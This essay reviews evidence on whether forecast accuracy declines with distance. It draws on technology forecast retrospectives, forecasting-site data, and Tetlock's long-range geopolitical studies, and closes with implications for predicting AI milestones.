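Open Philanthropy, the foundation Muehlhauser was writing for in 2019, funded a larger test of long-range forecasts. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, aimed to check at least 400 of them and see whether accuracy varied with method, distance, subject and other features. Muehlhauser chose documents whose authors had put serious effort into forecasting ten or more years ahead. He advised against drawing major conclusions from the results.

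His main objection was that Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, someone forecast which antennas deep-space stations would have in 1985. The stations already had those antennas in 1972, so Mullins marked the forecast wrong by 13 years. (Under Kott and Perconti's rule it would have been right.)

Another forecast, from 1978, was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. It also counted as wrong, though the actual figure of 58.5% seems close, because employment had already reached 55% in 1985. That was five years early, and the 30% rule allowed an error of only 3.6 years.

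Other mistakes made the forecasters look more accurate. A forecast that fusion would not be a significant source of energy in 2000 does not predict when fusion will arrive, yet many forecasts of this kind were recorded as having a timing error of zero. Because the mistakes go in both directions, it is hard to say whether the overall success rate is too high or too low.

Muehlhauser argued more broadly that most old long-range forecasts can't teach us much, however carefully someone grades them. Many are too vague. For example, one forecast from 1964 was that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

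Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. In 1967 someone forecast that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over by 2000. Mullins found two sources for the actual figure, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 or over.

Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were, and there is usually no simple baseline for judging how hard their task was. They had little reason to be careful. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the best-known long-range studies had ever checked the forecasts afterward.

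Kott and Perconti are more optimistic. They found it fairly easy to judge whether a technology had reached a given stage of development, and they conclude that its long-term future is "not unknowable". But they had already discarded the vague statements, so they showed only that some old forecasts can be scored, which doesn't refute Muehlhauser's claim about the rest.

A former prediction-market trader replied to Muehlhauser that the question has no general answer, because predictability depends on the subject. The Sun will almost certainly exist in ten years, but nobody can say how a coin tossed on that day will land. This is a good objection to any single figure for long-range accuracy, and it also applies to comparisons between short-range and long-range forecasts. If the two sets of forecasts cover different subjects, a difference in accuracy may be due to the subjects rather than the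 distance.

### Large collections of probability forecasts

Forecasting websites avoid much of the vagueness, and they record probabilities. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, the pseudonymous writer niplav analysed data from two of these sites. The data included about 48,000 readings of the Metaculus community's forecasts and about 44,000 individual forecasts from PredictionBook, a less formal site where users write questions and judge the answers themselves. The questions resolved between a day and ten years after the forecasts.

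How far ahead a forecast was made seemed to make almost no difference to its accuracy. The correlation between a forecast's Brier score and the time until its question resolved was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.

In *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, Dillon (2021) found that, surprisingly, distant forecasts on PredictionBook had better scores than near ones.

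| Time to resolution | Actual Brier score | Expected score if perfectly calibrated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 0.162 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| 1–3 years | 0.162 | 0.139 | 0.023 |
| 3–5 years | 0.149 | 0.126 | 0.023 |
| Over 5 years | 0.140 | 0.118 | 0.022 |

The expected score improves by almost as much as the actual score, which suggests that the distant questions were easier. Forecasters gave fewer probabilities near 50% and more low ones, and they were usually right. The difference between the two scores hardly changes, so the forecasters showed little sign of becoming better or worse judges at longer distances. On Metaculus, by contrast, the actual score worsened from 0.151 for forecasts under a year ahead to 0.169 for the most distant group.

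People choose which questions to ask, and they probably choose easier ones about the far future. A question about next month is often about something in doubt, such as a close vote, while a question about the next decade may be about a dramatic event that is unlikely to happen.

If a forecaster gives the eventual winner of an election a 50% chance a year ahead and 70% a month ahead, the Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.09, where lower is better. If the same forecaster gives a border change a 10% chance ten years ahead and 2% a year ahead, and the border does not change, the scores are 0.01 and 0.0004. The later forecast is better on each question, but the ten-year forecast about the border scores better than the one-month forecast about the election. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox, and Dillon thinks it is a very plausible explanation of his result.

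Comparing forecasts on the same question is therefore more reliable, because the subject doesn't change. When niplav did this, forecasts made closer to resolution were generally more accurate on both sites.

Even this comparison can exaggerate how much forecasters learn. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within ten years, with the yearly chance staying constant. If it hasn't happened after nine years, its chance of happening in the last year is only about 7%. A forecaster who lowers the probability as time runs out will usually get a better score, without knowing anything new about the event.

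Another problem is that both writers measured distance as the time until a question resolved, which can be much shorter than the time to its target date. If 100 questions have five-year deadlines and each has a 50% chance of "yes", about 50 will resolve "yes" along the way, and the other 50 will resolve "no" after the full five years. Anyone who looks only at the questions that took five years to resolve will see that none of the events happened and wrongly conclude that forecasts of 50% were far too high.

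This may partly explain Dillon's other main finding, that events happened less often than forecast and that the shortfall grew with distance. On the lines he fitted to the PredictionBook data, events given a 70% chance happened about 64% of the time when forecast less than a year ahead, but 49% of the time when forecast more than five years ahead. Dillon suggests that people forget how rarely such events happen. That may also be true, but his data can't separate the two explanations.

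Data from the two sites can't yet show much about the accuracy of forecasts made decades ahead. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found only eight questions that had a scorable forecast five years before resolution. Depending on the method, niplav's estimates of the distance at which forecasts become no better than chance ranged from less than a day to more than 10²⁰ years.

How quickly accuracy declines with distance also seems to depend on the forecaster. Muehlhauser reproduces results from the Good Judgment Project, a series of forecasting tournaments in which most questions looked one to six months ahead. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance at that distance, and were roughly as accurate as they were 125 days before closing.

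### Nuclear weapons and borders up to 25 years ahead

*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored probability forecasts over much longer distances. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 estimated the chance that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible changes to national borders. Each person answered the same question for all three deadlines, so the subject stayed the same as the distance grew.

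Tetlock and colleagues found that accuracy fell slowly as forecasts looked further ahead. The average Brier score (lower is better) rose by about 0.002 for each extra year in forecasts about nuclear weapons and 0.005 in forecasts about borders. A 25-year forecast was therefore about 0.04 worse than a 5-year forecast on nuclear weapons and 0.10 worse on borders. Even at 25 years, the border forecasts scored about 0.15, well below the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%.

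Always saying 50% is too easy a standard, because most countries' status did not change. Someone who knew in advance that 9 of the 40 border questions would end in a change, but not which ones, could have scored 0.17 by giving each question a 22.5% chance of change. The forecasters did slightly better than that.

The nuclear questions also became harder as the deadline moved further away. Of the 42 questions, one had ended in a change within five years and five had within 25. A forecaster who knew only those frequencies would have scored 0.02 at five years and 0.10 at 25, a worsening about twice as large as the actual forecasters'. Much of the growth in their error therefore came from having more changes to predict, and it isn't evidence that their judgement failed at long range.

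Nuclear specialists were more accurate than everyone else on the nuclear questions (an average score of 0.034, compared with 0.057), but specialists on borders did no better than others on the border questions (0.097, compared with 0.092). Averaging several people's forecasts also improved accuracy, most of all at 25 years.

Many forecasters raised their probabilities too little for later deadlines. If a country has a 20% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons in each five-year period, the chance is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Most people whose first answer was 10% or more gave lower long-range probabilities than the same method would produce. They may have stayed too close to their first answer, though some may have expected the risk to fall.

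Tetlock and colleagues warn against drawing broad conclusions. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the period was relatively calm. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero.

In Tetlock's earlier and much larger study of political forecasts, experts predicted about 16% of the variation in outcomes one or two years ahead and about 13% at longer distances, mostly three to five years, on the study's own measure. People often cite the study for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance after about five years, but Muehlhauser found that the reported decline was smaller than he had assumed.

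### What applies to AI

In the technology studies, forecasts about computing were more accurate than others. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the 1967 forecasts on computers and communication correct, but less than about half in every other field. In Kott and Perconti's collection, forecasts about gathering and processing information averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better. Albright attributes the difference to computing already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to follow.

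Some AI forecasts can use the same method. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who in 1995 plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. Because their target was only two years away, the example shows the value of a good measure but is little evidence of how distance affects accuracy.

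Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that human-level AI has no comparable measure. The success of military forecasts about robots is also weaker evidence than it seems, because an "unmanned" tank could be driven by remote control.

The slow decline in accuracy that Tetlock and colleagues found is even less likely to apply to AI timelines. It comes from forecasts about borders and nuclear arsenals, which seldom change, and forecasters can roughly estimate how often they do from dozens of countries. AI test scores can go from very low to very high in two years, and human-level AI will arrive only once. The drop that Fye and colleagues found beyond ten years is a closer guide to dated AI milestones, although it comes from forecasts of other technologies, scored by a single rule.

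Repeated surveys of researchers show that comparing forecasts on the same question works for AI too, but the scoring rule still matters. If DeepSeek's result counts, the 2016 survey's date for the Putnam competition was about 25 years too late, and the 2022 survey's was about two years too late. Those dates were 35 and five years away when the surveys were taken, so the 30% rule allows errors of 10.5 and 1.5 years. Both forecasts are therefore scored as wrong, even though the error shrank by more than twenty years.
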